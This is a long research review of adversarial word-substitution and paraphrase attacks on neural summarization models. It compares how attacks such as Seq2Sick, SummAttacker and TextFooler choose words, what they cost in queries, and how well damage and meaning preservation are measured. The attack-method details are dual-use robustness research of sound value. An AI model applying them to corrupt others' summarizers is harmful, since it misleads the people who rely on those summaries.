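Seq2Sick has no fixed limit on the number of changed words. The second term of the objective, a group lasso penalty, keeps the number low by treating all the entries in a word's shift as one group. At each step, the penalty shortens every shift by the same amount and sets any shift shorter than that to zero. If the amount is 0.2, a shift of length 1 shrinks to 0.8 and one of length 0.15 becomes zero. The more common squared penalty would shrink both by the same proportion without reducing either to zero, so nearly every word in the document could change.

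A smaller weight λ₁ makes success more likely but allows more changes. Cheng and colleagues set it to 1, and their attack then changed about two words on average when it had one target word and about nine when it had three. SummAttacker's budget b is set before the attack, whereas the number of words Seq2Sick changes is known only afterward. To compare the two at the same b, a researcher would have to adjust λ₁ for each document or count every attack that exceeded b as a failure.

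Searching all positions together could in principle find harmful pairs of substitutions that a greedy search misses. But Seq2Sick is not guaranteed to find the best set of changes, because gradient descent may also stop at a poor solution and the embeddings have to jump from one word to another.

### Choosing words by deleting them

A black-box attack can estimate a word's importance by removing it. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, use this method in TextFooler. They delete each word in turn and record how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls, with an extra term if the label itself changes. The corresponding score for a summarizer would be

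$$I_i=\log P(y\mid x;\theta)-\log P(y\mid x_{\setminus i};\theta)$$

where x∖ᵢ is the document without word i. This requires access to the model's probabilities. If the attacker sees only the text of the summaries, they can compare the summary before and after each deletion, for example with ROUGE. That is a coarser signal, since many deletions will lower the probability of the summary without changing a single word in it.

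TextFooler then goes through the words from most to least important and tests every candidate that passes its filters. If any candidates change the label, it picks the one of those that keeps the text most similar to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence in the original label most and moves on to the next word. An attack on a summarizer could follow the same steps and stop once ROUGE has fallen by a set amount.

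#### How much the ranking helps

Studies of classifiers differ on how much ranking the words helps. Jin and colleagues attacked a BERT model that classifies short film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% when they ranked the words first, but only to 68.3% when they chose the words at random. On news items, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5% with ranking and to 80.8% with random choice.

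Yoo and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier on the same collection of film reviews and found that ranking the words made almost no difference. With counter-fitted neighbours as candidates, the attack succeeded on 17.0% of the reviews when it ranked words by the effect of deleting them and on 17.6% when it took them in random order.

The budget probably explains much of the disagreement. Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words in both versions of their attack, so each badly chosen word used up part of the budget. Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue until it succeeded or had tried every word, so a bad order mostly made it change more words than necessary. They also set stricter similarity thresholds, which left fewer substitutes. For attacks on a summarizer, the order should matter more with a budget of 5% than with no limit on the number of changed words.

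The source of the substitutes also makes a difference. On the longer Yelp reviews, Yoo and colleagues got these results against BERT:

| How the attack orders the words | Success and runs, counter-fitted neighbours | Success and runs, HowNet substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 33.7%, 189 runs | 91.9%, 364 runs |
| Size of the gradient | 33.2%, 55 runs | 77.6%, 189 runs |
| Random | 29.9%, 61 runs | 72.3%, 279 runs |

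In most of Yoo and colleagues' tests, ranking words by gradient was no better than ranking them by deletion, even though it requires access to the model's internals. This doesn't show that gradients are of little use in general, because the tests used only the size of each word's gradient, which indicates how sensitive the model is to some shift at that position. HotFlip and SummAttacker also compare the gradient's direction with the shifts that real substitutes would cause.

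#### Objections to deletion

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, point out that removing a word to test its importance changes the meaning of the text. A drop in the model's confidence may mean that the word was important or merely that the remaining text is odd. They add that testing words this way is inefficient for long texts.

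The first objection is more serious for summarizers. If an attack deletes "heart" from a report that a president may need heart surgery, a good summarizer should stop mentioning the heart, since the document no longer does. Deleting words therefore identifies those whose content appears in the summary. These may be poor targets for a synonym attack if the model handles their synonyms well.

Maheshwary and colleagues rank words by testing actual substitutes, and limit the number of tests in two ways. First, they run the text once through a separate model with attention weights, which they trained on a different dataset, to get a weight for each word. Second, they generate all the substitutes for each word and group the altered texts with locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar vectors the same short code. The attack then tests one random text from each group. A word's final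 score is the largest fall in the victim model's confidence across these tests, multiplied by the word's attention weight.

On average, this used 75% fewer runs than earlier attacks and lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points. Its advantage over SummAttacker's rule is that a word with a high attention weight gets a low score if its substitutes have little effect. But these results come from classification and entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Grouping could also save fewer runs with only ten candidates per word than with larger sets.

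An attack can also reduce the number of model runs by ranking sentences first. *TextBugger* (2018) describes a black-box attack that finds the important sentences and then uses deletion to rank the words in them. In a 700-word article with 35 sentences of 20 words, testing each sentence once and then each word in the top five sentences would take 35 + 100 = 135 runs, compared with 700 for testing every word. Thota and Nilizadeh don't need to rank sentences because they always alter the opening ones.

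### What each method costs

A deletion-based attack runs the model n times to rank the words, then up to K times for each of the b words it changes. With n = 700, b = 35 and K = 10, the total is at most 700 + 350 = 1,050 runs, not counting the first run on the unaltered document. A gradient-based attack needs one gradient computation per change, or 35 in total.

| Method | Cost | 70-word text, b = 1 | 700-word article, b = 35 |
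|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, every candidate tested | bK runs | 10 | 350 |
| Deletion ranking, then every candidate tested | n + bK runs | 80 | 1,050 |
| Greedy search over every word and candidate | just under nbK runs if b > 1 | 700 | about 239,000 |
| Gradient recomputed after each change | b gradient computations | 1 | 35 |

The greedy search in the third row tests every possible substitution in the document, keeps the most damaging one and repeats. For a long article, this would almost always take too many model runs. The query limit that Li and colleagues used for classifiers, K times the length of the text, would allow 7,000 runs here, which is enough for deletion but not for this search.

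For long texts, the measured number of model runs is of the same order of magnitude as the estimate for deletion. TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, needed between 3,343 and 4,403 runs on average for news articles of 885 words. It should need more runs than an attack with K = 10 and a 5% budget, because it starts with 50 candidates per word and changed 10 to 12% of the words in these articles.

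For summarizers, the number of runs understates how much slower black-box attacks are than white-box attacks. A classifier gives its answer in one pass, but a summarizer runs its decoder once for every token it writes. A black-box attacker sees only the finished text, so each run must produce a complete summary. A white-box attack already has the reference summary, so the decoder can process all of that summary's tokens in a single pass. The backward pass adds computation and uses more memory, but 35 gradient computations should still take far less time than generating 1,050 summaries.

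SummAttacker also needs predictions from BART to build the candidate sets, and a perplexity calculation for words of several tokens. Chen and colleagues do not report how many runs the attack took. The amount of computation in Seq2Sick depends on the number of steps, since each step requires one gradient computation regardless of n and b. According to Cheng and colleagues, the slowest part is finding the nearest vocabulary word for each embedding.

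Longer searches can find attacks that a simple ranking misses. In the tests on Yelp reviews with counter-fitted neighbours, Yoo and colleagues raised the success rate from 33.7% to 47.2% with particle swarm optimization, which repeatedly alters and recombines a population of texts. This took an average of 20,279 runs, compared with 189 for deletion ranking. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking when inputs are long or time is limited.

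An attacker without access to the victim's gradients could also compute gradients on a different model and hope that the altered document works on both. Jin and colleagues tested whether texts altered by their deletion-based attack transfer between classifiers. When one classifier had misclassified an altered long film review, a second classifier still classified it correctly 75 to 90% of the time. For an entailment task with very short sentences, the figure was 49 to 68%. If summarizers behave similarly, gradients from another model would be a quick way to shortlist substitutes, but the attacker would still have to test them on the target.

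## How much does a summary suffer when a few words change?

In the most direct test of synonym attacks on modern summarizers, Chen and colleagues found that replacing one word in a short news text lowered one summarizer's ROUGE-1 score by about a tenth. Replacing 5% of the tokens in longer articles lowered another summarizer's average ROUGE score by about a fifth. Other researchers report effects ranging from almost none to near-complete control over the summary, but they changed different numbers of words and measured damage differently.

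### SummAttacker's results on two datasets

Chen and colleagues attacked four existing summarizers. BART and ProphetNet are pretrained models, and ProphetNet learned to predict several upcoming words at once instead of just the next one. R3F and SSTIA are methods for training a summarizer. R3F adds random noise during fine-tuning (further training on one task) to keep the model's internal representations stable, and SSTIA creates additional training examples by mixing decoder inputs. With ten candidates per word, and one changed word on Gigaword or 5% of the tokens on CNN/DailyMail, SummAttacker reduced the models' ROUGE scores to:

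| Model | Gigaword: ROUGE-1 / 2 / L | CNN/DailyMail: ROUGE-1 / 2 / L |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 35.23 / 15.64 / 32.52 | 36.45 / 12.29 / 33.36 |
| ProphetNet | 35.56 / 15.87 / 32.79 | 36.98 / 12.68 / 33.80 |
| R3F | 35.69 / 16.29 / 32.91 | 37.28 / 12.98 / 34.83 |
| SSTIA | 36.55 / 16.90 / 33.25 | 37.49 / 13.05 / 35.15 |

Chen and colleagues show the scores on unaltered documents only in a bar chart, but they state the exact loss for two of these models, so we can calculate the clean scores by adding the loss to the score after the attack. SSTIA's ROUGE-1 score on Gigaword fell by 4.01 points, from 40.56 to 36.55, or 9.9%. R3F's average across the three ROUGE measures on CNN/DailyMail fell by 7.33 points, from 35.69 to 28.36, or 20.5%.

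The bar chart makes these losses look larger than they are because its vertical axis starts at 20. R3F's bar for CNN/DailyMail shrinks by nearly half, although the score fell by only a fifth.

The two percentages also measure slightly different things, because R3F's average includes ROUGE-2 and SSTIA's figure does not. ROUGE-2 usually falls by a larger proportion than ROUGE-1, since one wrong word can break two matching word pairs.

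Two comparisons are missing. The first is a control that replaces the same number of words at random from the same candidate lists. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the 4.01-point drop is due to SummAttacker's choice of word and substitute, and how much would have resulted from any substitution. The second is a baseline for factual errors. Chen and colleagues scored the attacked summaries with QuestEval, which checks how well a summary answers questions about its document, and the four models scored between 19.76 and 20.21 on CNN/DailyMail. They do not report QuestEval scores for the unaltered articles, so the size of the drop is unknown.

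### What a loss in ROUGE can hide

If a summary and its reference both have eight words, losing one matching word lowers ROUGE-1 by 12.5 points. An average loss of 4.01 points could therefore mean that about one summary in three lost a single matching word, or that one in ten became worthless while the rest stayed the same. The average does not distinguish between these cases, which would be very different problems for someone who relies on the summaries.

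The size of the loss for a single summary can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues print SSTIA's summaries for two attacked texts, and readers can calculate ROUGE-1 for each summary by doubling the number of words it shares with the reference and dividing by the total number of words in both.

In the first text, about the Philippine president, the attack replaced "spokesman" with "spokesperson". SSTIA's summary changed from "philippine president may need heart surgery" to "ramos may need heart surgery". The reference is "philippine president hospitalized may need heart surgery". Ramos was the president, so the new summary is still correct, but ROUGE-1 fell from 92.3 to 66.7.

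In the second text, the attack replaced "wildfire" with "bonfire" in a report about a fire near the Sun Valley ski area. SSTIA's summary changed from "hundreds more homes evacuated as wildfire threatens ski resort" to "hundreds more homes evacuated as winds push bonfire closer to california ski resort". Sun Valley is in Idaho, and the text does not mention California. ROUGE-1 fell only from 52.2 to 44.4, because the new summary lost "wildfire" but gained "winds", which is also in the reference.

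The harmless change lowered the ROUGE score by more than three times as many points as the one that moved the fire to another state. Two hand-picked examples do not show how often this happens, but they are a reason not to treat a fall in ROUGE as a count of errors.

### Did the attack target each model separately?

SummAttacker needs a gradient, and Chen and colleagues do not say whether they took it from each victim model or only from BART. They describe the attack in general terms as searching for vulnerable words "for the target model", which suggests a separate attack on each. But they also call BART the "backbone" of the method and report results on an attacked test set, as if all the models shared one.

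The printed examples suggest that SSTIA and DASum, a model that Chen and colleagues trained to resist the attack, were given the same set of altered texts. The substitution SSTIA received matched the one DASum received in the Ramos text, and again in the wildfire text. Two separate attacks could have chosen the same word and substitute, but they would have had to do so in both texts.

If all four models were given the same altered documents, only BART faced a white-box attack. The results for the other models would then show how well documents altered to attack BART transfer to them, and an attack that used their own gradients might do more damage. After the attack, BART has the lowest ROUGE scores of the four on both datasets, which would fit this explanation, but it may also have had the lowest scores before the attack.

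### Are short documents more vulnerable?

Chen and colleagues conclude that summarizers are more vulnerable on short documents than on long ones. They suggest that a model depends more on each word of a short input, whereas in a long article it can find the same information elsewhere. This is plausible for news, which often repeats its main facts.

The reported numerical losses are larger for the long articles, though. The budgets also differed greatly, at one word versus about 35, so the comparison depends on what the losses are divided by. It also depends on which of the two reported lengths for Gigaword texts, 70 words or 30.1, is the right one to use.

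| | Gigaword, if texts have 70 words | Gigaword, if texts have 30.1 words | CNN/DailyMail, 700 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 1 | 1 | 35 |
| Share of the text changed | 1.4% | 3.3% | 5% |
| Share of the ROUGE score lost | 9.9% | 9.9% | 20.5% |
| Loss per changed word | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.6% |
| Loss per 1% of the text changed | 6.9% | 3.0% | 4.1% |

Summaries of the short texts lost about 17 times as much quality per changed word as summaries of the long articles. Per 1% of words changed, they lost more than summaries of the long articles if the short texts had 70 words, and less if they had 30. A 5% budget, as on CNN/DailyMail, would have allowed three changes in a 70-word text but only one in a 30-word text.

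The table compares SSTIA's ROUGE-1 with R3F's average, so the true ratios could be quite different. Dividing by the number of changes also assumes all 35 were equally harmful. If the attack changed the most important words first, the first change in a long article probably did much more than 0.6% damage, and the last few may have done almost none.

ROUGE also exaggerates the difference between short and long documents, because short documents usually have short summaries. One lost match lowers the score by 12.5 points when the summary and reference have eight words each, but by only 2 points when they have 50. If an attack caused exactly one wrong word in every summary, the short summaries would appear much more vulnerable.

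A long article may also have fewer words worth changing than its length suggests. Thota and Nilizadeh restrict their synonym swaps to the opening sentences because summarizers rely heavily on them. If an attack made 35 changes in the first 100 words, it would alter 35% of the passage that matters most while staying within a 5% budget. Chen and colleagues do not report where their changes fell.

The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that a single substitution does more harm on average in a short text. It is still unknown whether short texts are also more vulnerable when the same share of words changes. To find out, researchers would have to attack the same model on short and long texts with the same proportional budget.

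### Earlier results against LSTM summarizers

Success rates were much higher in the experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in 2018. Their victim was a two-layer LSTM with attention, trained on 380,000 pairs of texts and summaries from Gigaword. With the whole vocabulary as candidates and no fixed budget, Seq2Sick achieved the following on 1,000 Gigaword texts:

| Goal of the attack | Success rate | Average words changed | Share of a 30.1-word text |
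|---|---|---|---|
| Different word at every position | 86.0% | 2.17 | 7% |
| One forced keyword | 99.8% | 2.04 | 7% |
| Two forced keywords | 96.5% | 4.96 | 16% |
| Three forced keywords | 43.0% | 8.86 | 29% |

Results were similar on DUC2003 and DUC2004, two other collections of short news texts, where the attack changed the summary at every position in 85.2% and 84.2% of cases. Forcing two keywords into the summary was somewhat harder on these datasets, with success rates of 87.6% and 87.8%, and forcing three succeeded in fewer than 40% of cases.

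The goal changes across the three keyword rows along with the number of substitutions, so the rows don't show that a larger budget helps less and less. The attack used more substitutions for three keywords because the task was harder, and it still failed more than half the time. To isolate the budget's effect, Cheng and colleagues would have had to keep the goal the same and limit the number of changes.

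#### Why "different at every position" is a weak test

Adding one word to the front of a summary is usually enough to pass this test, and reordering the words can also work. For example, "President yeltsin stays home after illness" differs at every position from "yeltsin stays home after illness". Cheng and colleagues nevertheless describe summaries that pass as entirely different from the originals.

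One of their own examples has a similar problem. After the attack replaced "asia" with "lynn", the summary changed from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world". Three of the five words in the new summary, "a", "the" and "world", also occur in the old one. The summary was not good even before the attack.

In another example, the document reports that Slobodan Milosevic had ordered most of his army units back to their barracks and might well avoid an attack by NATO. The attack replaced "ordered" with "jean-sebastien", and the summary changed from "milosevic orders army back to barracks" to "nato may not attack kosovo". The two summaries have no words in common, but the second covers a different part of the same sentence, and the original text largely supports it. An 86.0% success rate on this test therefore does not mean that 86.0% of the new summaries were false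 or useless.

The test at the other extreme counts any change in the output, however small. Cheng and colleagues report that Ebrahimi and colleagues' gradient attack, limited to one changed word, altered the output of a summarizer in 76.24% of cases and that of a translation model in 98.8%. The lower rate for the summarizer is to be expected, because a summary leaves out most words of the input, whereas a translation has to account for almost all of them.

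#### From LSTMs to transformers

BART and the other models attacked with SummAttacker are transformers, which use attention throughout instead of processing the text one word at a time. Cheng and colleagues also tried Seq2Sick on a transformer that takes pieces of words as input, and found that the success rate for one forced keyword was 17% lower, which would be about 83% on any of their three datasets.

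The altered inputs were also less similar to the originals than those for the LSTM, with a score 0.13 lower on BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences. Cheng and colleagues take the attack's lower success rate, despite these larger changes, as a sign that transformers are more robust. However, the two models also differed in how they split text into tokens, which affects the available substitutes.

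The success rates for LSTMs show that a few arbitrary words could control an older model's output, though the attack had to change about 7% of the text even for the easiest goals. These rates should not be taken as estimates for current summarizers.

### The claim that word substitution has little effect

Li and Liu (2023), by contrast, argue in *Summarization Attack via Paraphrasing (Student Abstract)* that word substitution rarely influences summarizers because these models use information from whole sentences. They therefore attacked by rewriting sentences.

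Their attack deletes each sentence of an article in turn, reruns the summarizer and records how far ROUGE falls. It then paraphrases the sentences whose deletion lowered ROUGE the most. The budget was 20% of the sentences, with a maximum of five. If sentences average 20 words, five contain 100 words, nearly three times as many as SummAttacker could change in a 700-word article.

The victim was PEGASUS, and the test used 1,000 articles from XSum, a dataset of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. Li and Liu compared three ways of altering the sentences, each with three ways of ranking them. TF-IDF ranks sentences by how distinctive their words are, and TextRank by how similar they are to the other sentences in the article. The falls in ROUGE were:

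| How the attack ranked sentences | Translated to German and back | Deleted | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 10.3 | 13.2 | 13.3 |
| TextRank | 11.3 | 12.9 | 12.0 |
| Effect of deletion on PEGASUS | 14.3 | 17.8 | 18.4 |

Paraphrasing did the most damage, at 18.4 points, but deleting the same sentences did nearly as much, at 17.8. With TextRank, deletion did more damage than paraphrasing. The choice of sentences mattered more than whether they were paraphrased or deleted.

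Li and Liu did not include an attack that replaces individual words, so this table does not test the claim about words. The results show that a summarizer can be sensitive to changes in important sentences, but they leave open whether it is also sensitive to changes in important words.

The articles came from XSum's training split, and the PEGASUS model had been trained on XSum. It may have partly memorized the reference summaries, which would make its scores on the unaltered articles unusually high and the drops larger than on new articles.

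#### A later comparison with word-level attacks

Li (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Generative Models*, a doctoral thesis, repeats the claim but adds the missing comparison. The tests cover PEGASUS, T5 and BART on five datasets, and one of the rival attacks is TextFooler. Here are the falls in ROUGE-1 on two of the datasets:

| Victim model | XSum: TextFooler | XSum: paraphrasing | CNN/DailyMail: TextFooler | CNN/DailyMail: paraphrasing |
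|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 27.89 | 31.61 | 22.15 | 22.71 |
| T5 | 28.51 | 32.01 | 25.12 | 27.43 |
| BART | 25.48 | 33.14 | 24.58 | 30.87 |

Paraphrasing did more damage than TextFooler in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but TextFooler's word substitutions did 77% to 98% as much. On these figures, word substitution has a large effect. PEGASUS had a ROUGE-1 score of 47.60 on clean XSum inputs, so a drop of 27.89 would leave it with less than half that score.

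Readers have good reason to be careful with these numbers. Li does not report how many words TextFooler changed, or how the tests adapted this attack from classifiers to summarization. A loss this large might require replacing much of the article. Another table in the thesis gives 18.4 for the paraphrase attack on PEGASUS and XSum, the same figure as in the earlier paper, but the comparison with TextFooler gives 31.61, and the thesis does not explain the difference. The thesis defines success as a fall in ROUGE, but its discussion of the results also treats high values as a sign of good summaries.

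The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how large the damage is. It still counts against the claim that words hardly matter, since Li's only direct test does not support it.

The thesis also includes an example in which the attack paraphrased one of five sentences in a short text about a Viking burial site. The summary then added that some researchers had warned the site "could be cursed", which the altered text does not say. In another example, about a lake under the Antarctic ice, the paraphrase left out that the lake had probably been isolated for 15 million years. Some of the damage from paraphrasing may therefore come from information lost in the rewriting.

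#### Edits that do not target the model

Hilmi (2025), in *IndoSum-Attacker*, tested BART and its multilingual version, mBART, on IndoSum, a dataset of Indonesian texts. The five types of edit were synonym replacement, random insertion, random deletion, random swapping and back-translation, in which a text is translated into another language and back. All five lowered the models' scores, and back-translation did the most damage. At a modification level of 50%, the losses in ROUGE-L were:

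| Model | Before back-translation | After | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.532 | 0.491 | 7.7% |
| mBART | 0.791 | 0.674 | 14.8% |

Hilmi concludes that BART is more robust than mBART. But mBART scored higher after back-translation than BART did on the original texts, so a user who cared about summary quality would choose mBART.

If back-translation was also the most damaging edit at the 50% level, synonym replacement lowered BART's ROUGE score by at most 4.1 points at that level. SummAttacker lowered SSTIA's score by 4.01 points by changing one word. The two tests differ in language, dataset and ROUGE measure, so the comparison is only rough. The contrast likely arises because the edits in IndoSum-Attacker come from data augmentation, a way of producing extra training examples, and such edits are usually arbitrary. SummAttacker instead looks for a word that the summarizer relies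 on and a substitute that will mislead it.

This would also explain why Li and Liu believed that word substitution has little effect. Most words in an article have little influence on its summary, and most synonyms do little harm, but an attack can still succeed by finding the exceptions.

### What a budget curve would require

For synonym attacks on summarizers, none of these studies provides a budget curve, which would show how much a summary deteriorates as an attack changes one word, then two, then five. Chen and colleagues tested a single budget on each dataset. They varied the number of candidates on Gigaword, but that limit is separate from the number of words changed.

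They also replaced various shares of the words in Gigaword texts with common misspellings, and the scores of BART and SSTIA fell considerably. These results come close to a budget curve, but the misspellings were not synonyms, and the researchers did not choose them for their effect on the model.

Li measured the damage from paraphrasing between 5% and 30% of the sentences in an article and found that it levelled off above 20%. This may be because the attack normally changes at most five sentences. Five sentences is 20% of a 25-sentence article, so if the cap also applied in this test, which Li does not specify, raising the limit from 20% to 30% would have changed nothing for articles with 25 or more sentences.

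A proper curve would keep the victim model, the documents, the candidate lists and the search method the same, and vary only the budget. It would need three further measurements at each budget:

- the loss from the same number of random substitutions, to separate the effect of the search from the effect of any change
- the similarity between the altered and original documents, since a summary should change if the document's meaning has
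- the number of summaries with factual errors, because an average ROUGE score can fall without any

Researchers could then repeat the test on shortened versions of the same articles to see whether length matters. The reference summaries might mention facts that the shortened versions no longer contain, so it would be better to compare the model's summaries of each version before and after the attack.

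The computation would be manageable because a greedy attack that makes 35 changes one at a time also produces the documents with one, two, five, ten and 20 changes. After the 35 gradient computations, the only extra work for each article would be generating and scoring a summary at each budget, for both the attack and the random substitutions.

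## Does the altered document still mean the same?

A lower ROUGE score counts against a summarizer only if the altered document still means what the original meant. Researchers have checked this for attacks on summarizers, but with methods that would miss many changes of meaning. They have applied stricter checks to attacks on classifiers, and the success rate of one well-known attack fell by more than 70 percentage points as a result.

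### Comparing damage to the output with damage to the source

Michel and colleagues propose that an attack on a sequence-to-sequence model should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output. A good model should produce equivalent outputs for equivalent inputs, so if the outputs differ greatly, the model has failed.

To turn this into a score, let y be the reference, y_M the model's output for the original document x, and ŷ_M its output for the altered document x̂. A similarity measure s gives any two texts a score between 0 and 1. The output damage d and the combined score S are

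$$d=\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{s(y,y_M)-s(y,\hat{y}_M)}{s(y,y_M)}\Big\},\qquad S=s(x,\hat{x})+d$$

Output damage, d, is the share of its original score that the model loses, so models with different starting scores can be compared. If the output improves, the damage is zero. The attack succeeds if S exceeds 1, which is the same as d exceeding 1 − s(x, x̂).

With a source similarity of 0.9, for example, the attack succeeds if the output score falls from 0.50 to 0.40 (S = 1.1) but fails if it falls only to 0.47 (S = 0.96).

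A source similarity of 0.3 and an output damage of 0.8 also add up to 1.1, even though the altered source has little in common with the original. Michel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both numbers and using the sum only when a single figure is necessary.

The result also depends on the similarity measure. If we use ROUGE-1 for both the source and the summary, both SSTIA attacks from the previous section count as successful, but the harmless one scores higher. Each attack changed one of about 24 words in the source, so the source similarity is about 0.96. For the harmless change from "philippine president" to "ramos", the output damage is 0.28 and S is 1.24. For the summary that moved a fire from Idaho to California, the output damage is 0.15 and S is 1.11.

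One of Michel and colleagues' own examples shows the opposite error. They misspelled two words in a French sentence meaning "It was in July 1969", and the translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". A French reader would still understand the input, but the output has lost the month. Their measure nevertheless gave a source similarity of only 0.54 and an output damage of zero, so the attack counted as unsuccessful.

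### Which automatic measures agree with human raters

The measure in that example was chrF, which compares short sequences of characters. Michel and colleagues chose it over BLEU and METEOR after testing all three against human judgment. BLEU requires exact matches of words and word sequences, while METEOR also accepts words with the same stem and, in some languages, synonyms and paraphrases.

The raters scored pairs of texts from 0, for a completely different meaning or a meaningless sentence, to 5, for essentially the same meaning in well-formed language. A score of 2 meant that some key information differed, and 3 that only details did. They rated 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences, with one, two or three changed words, and 1,200 pairs of English translations. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided if they disagreed. The correlations with the human scores were:

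| Texts compared | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French sources, all attacks | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |
| French sources, nearest-neighbour substitutes only | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| French sources, misspellings only | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |

ChrF ranked first in every row, but its correlation of 0.586 with the French ratings means it accounts for only about a third of their variation (0.586² ≈ 0.34). Its lead over METEOR is also much smaller for word substitutions than for all attacks together, and is not statistically significant for the English translations. METEOR has more synonym data for English than for French, so it might match or beat chrF on English documents.

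Character-based measures such as chrF handle synonyms poorly because they compare spelling. "Attorney" and "barrister" both refer to lawyers but have no two adjacent letters in common. "Wildfire" and "bonfire" share the sequence "fire", although a bonfire is usually lit on purpose. ChrF would therefore rate "bonfire" as a closer substitute for "wildfire" than "barrister" is for "attorney".

Michel and colleagues give a chrF of 78 as a reference point because 90% of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5 scored above it. The share of pairs above 78 that had the same meaning could be different, and calculating it would also require the number of lower-rated pairs that scored above 78.

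### The human ratings of SummAttacker's documents

To check SummAttacker's documents, Chen and colleagues had three doctoral students score the original and altered texts of 100 randomly selected samples from 1 to 5 for meaning and grammar. They also used the Universal Sentence Encoder to compute a similarity score for each pair of documents.

| Dataset | Meaning: original, altered | Grammar: original, altered | Encoder similarity |
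|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | 4.4, 4.1 | 4.7, 4.5 | 0.96 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 4.4, 4.0 | 4.6, 4.2 | 0.94 |

The raters' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.54 for meaning and 0.48 for grammar, which Chen and colleagues call moderate. Kappa is 0 if raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

The question seems flawed, because the raters appear to have judged how much sense each text made by itself rather than whether it meant the same as the original. The original texts scored 4.4, but they would have scored 5 if the raters had judged sameness of meaning. A sentence in which Obama asks voters to support his party's economic policies makes perfect sense, so it would score well even if the original said "government" rather than "party".

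Chen and colleagues drew their sample at random, so it presumably included documents whose summaries barely changed. A synonym attack is most convincing if the documents whose summaries got worse also kept their meaning. Most of the damage may have come from the minority of documents whose meaning had changed, and separate averages for similarity and ROUGE cannot rule this out. To check, the raters would have to score the documents with damaged summaries as a separate group.

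### Why whole-document similarity stays high

A sentence encoder compresses the whole text into one vector, so a single word has only a small influence on it. Take a toy encoder that adds up one vector per word, with all the word vectors equally long and at right angles to each other. If an attack replaces k of the n words with completely unrelated ones, the cosine similarity of the two texts is

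$$\frac{n-k}{n}$$

The toy encoder gives a similarity of 0.967 for one change in 30 words and 0.95 for 35 changes in 700 words. If Gigaword texts have about 30 words, SummAttacker's measured similarities of 0.96 and 0.94 are slightly lower than these. The toy encoder is much simpler than a real one, but it shows that a similarity of 0.96 does not prove that the substitute was a synonym, because the score could mostly reflect how few words the attack changed.

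Chiang and Lee ran a similar test with real encoders. They took news items that TextFooler had attacked and replaced one to ten of the words it had changed, using a different kind of substitute each time. The average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80 even when the substitutes were random common words. Antonyms scored almost the same as synonyms, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored the same as synonyms for the right sense.

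These similarities came from a window of 15 words around the latest change, which should make each change affect the score more. When Chiang and Lee compared the whole texts, as Chen and colleagues did for SummAttacker, the similarities were higher still. The difference between a window and the whole text would be much larger in a 700-word article than in these news items, which averaged 39 words.

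Newer encoders, including the best-rated one in a widely used software package, had the same problem. Two models trained only on human ratings of sentence similarity were better at telling antonyms from synonyms, but one still did not separate synonyms of the right sense from other synonyms very well.

### Should a correct summary change too?

A summarizer doesn't need every word of the document, so a substitution matters only if it affects something that the summary should report. In the four published SummAttacker examples, the answer differs from case to case:

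| Substitution | Has the meaning changed? | New wording in the summary | Does the altered document support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "spokesman" to "spokesperson" | No | "ramos" | Yes |
| "attorney" to "barrister" | Slightly | "barris" | No, it isn't a word |
| "government" to "party" | Yes | "gop" | No |
| "wildfire" to "bonfire" | Yes | "bonfire" and "california" | Only "bonfire" |

"Government" and "party" are not synonyms, so an accurate summary of the altered text could say that Obama wants voters to back his party's policies. But "gop" is wrong for both versions because Obama was a Democrat, so the model made a real error.

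In the wildfire case, a faithful summary of the altered document should mention a bonfire, because the document now does. SSTIA's summary correctly included the word but also added California, which was an error. For the same altered text, DASum, the model that Chen and colleagues trained to resist the attack, produced "winds push wildfire closer to sun valley ski area". Chen and colleagues present this as the consistent answer. It matches the original document, and most editors would probably make the same correction, but the altered text does not mention a wildfire.

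DASum's summary is therefore robust if "bonfire" is a synonym and unfaithful if it is a new fact. In the radiology test from the first section, keeping the old word counts as a failure because the substitutions are meant to change the facts. Researchers have to decide which kind of substitution a robustness test uses before they score the summaries.

These examples also suggest a way to find errors without deciding whether each substitute is a synonym. If the altered document does not support the new summary, the model has made a mistake, whether or not the document's meaning changed. The mistake counts as damage from the attack only if the model's summary of the original document was correct.

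### Seq2Sick's sentiment check

Cheng and colleagues ran 500 sentences from DUC2003 through an online sentiment classifier. Seq2Sick changed the sentiment of 11 of them (2.2%), which they describe as evidence that the attack preserves semantic meaning.

Sentiment covers only a small part of what a news text reports. When the attack replaced "ordered" with "jean-sebastien" in the text about Milosevic's army, the sentence lost its main verb and stopped making sense, but a sentiment classifier would probably not rate it as more positive or negative. Replacing "asia" with "lynn" would probably not change the rating either. In another example, "congolese rebels" became "nordic detectives", so the text still describes fighting but misidentifies who was involved.

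A fairer test would include a control, such as replacing random words with other random words. If the sentiment of those texts also changed only 2% of the time, the check would not be evidence that Seq2Sick preserves meaning.

Cheng and colleagues also measured perplexity to see whether the altered sentences kept their syntactic structure:

| Goal of the attack | Perplexity, DUC2003 | Perplexity, DUC2004 |
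|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 102.02 | 121.09 |
| Different word at every position | 114.02 | 149.15 |
| One forced keyword | 159.54 | 199.01 |
| Two forced keywords | 352.12 | 384.80 |

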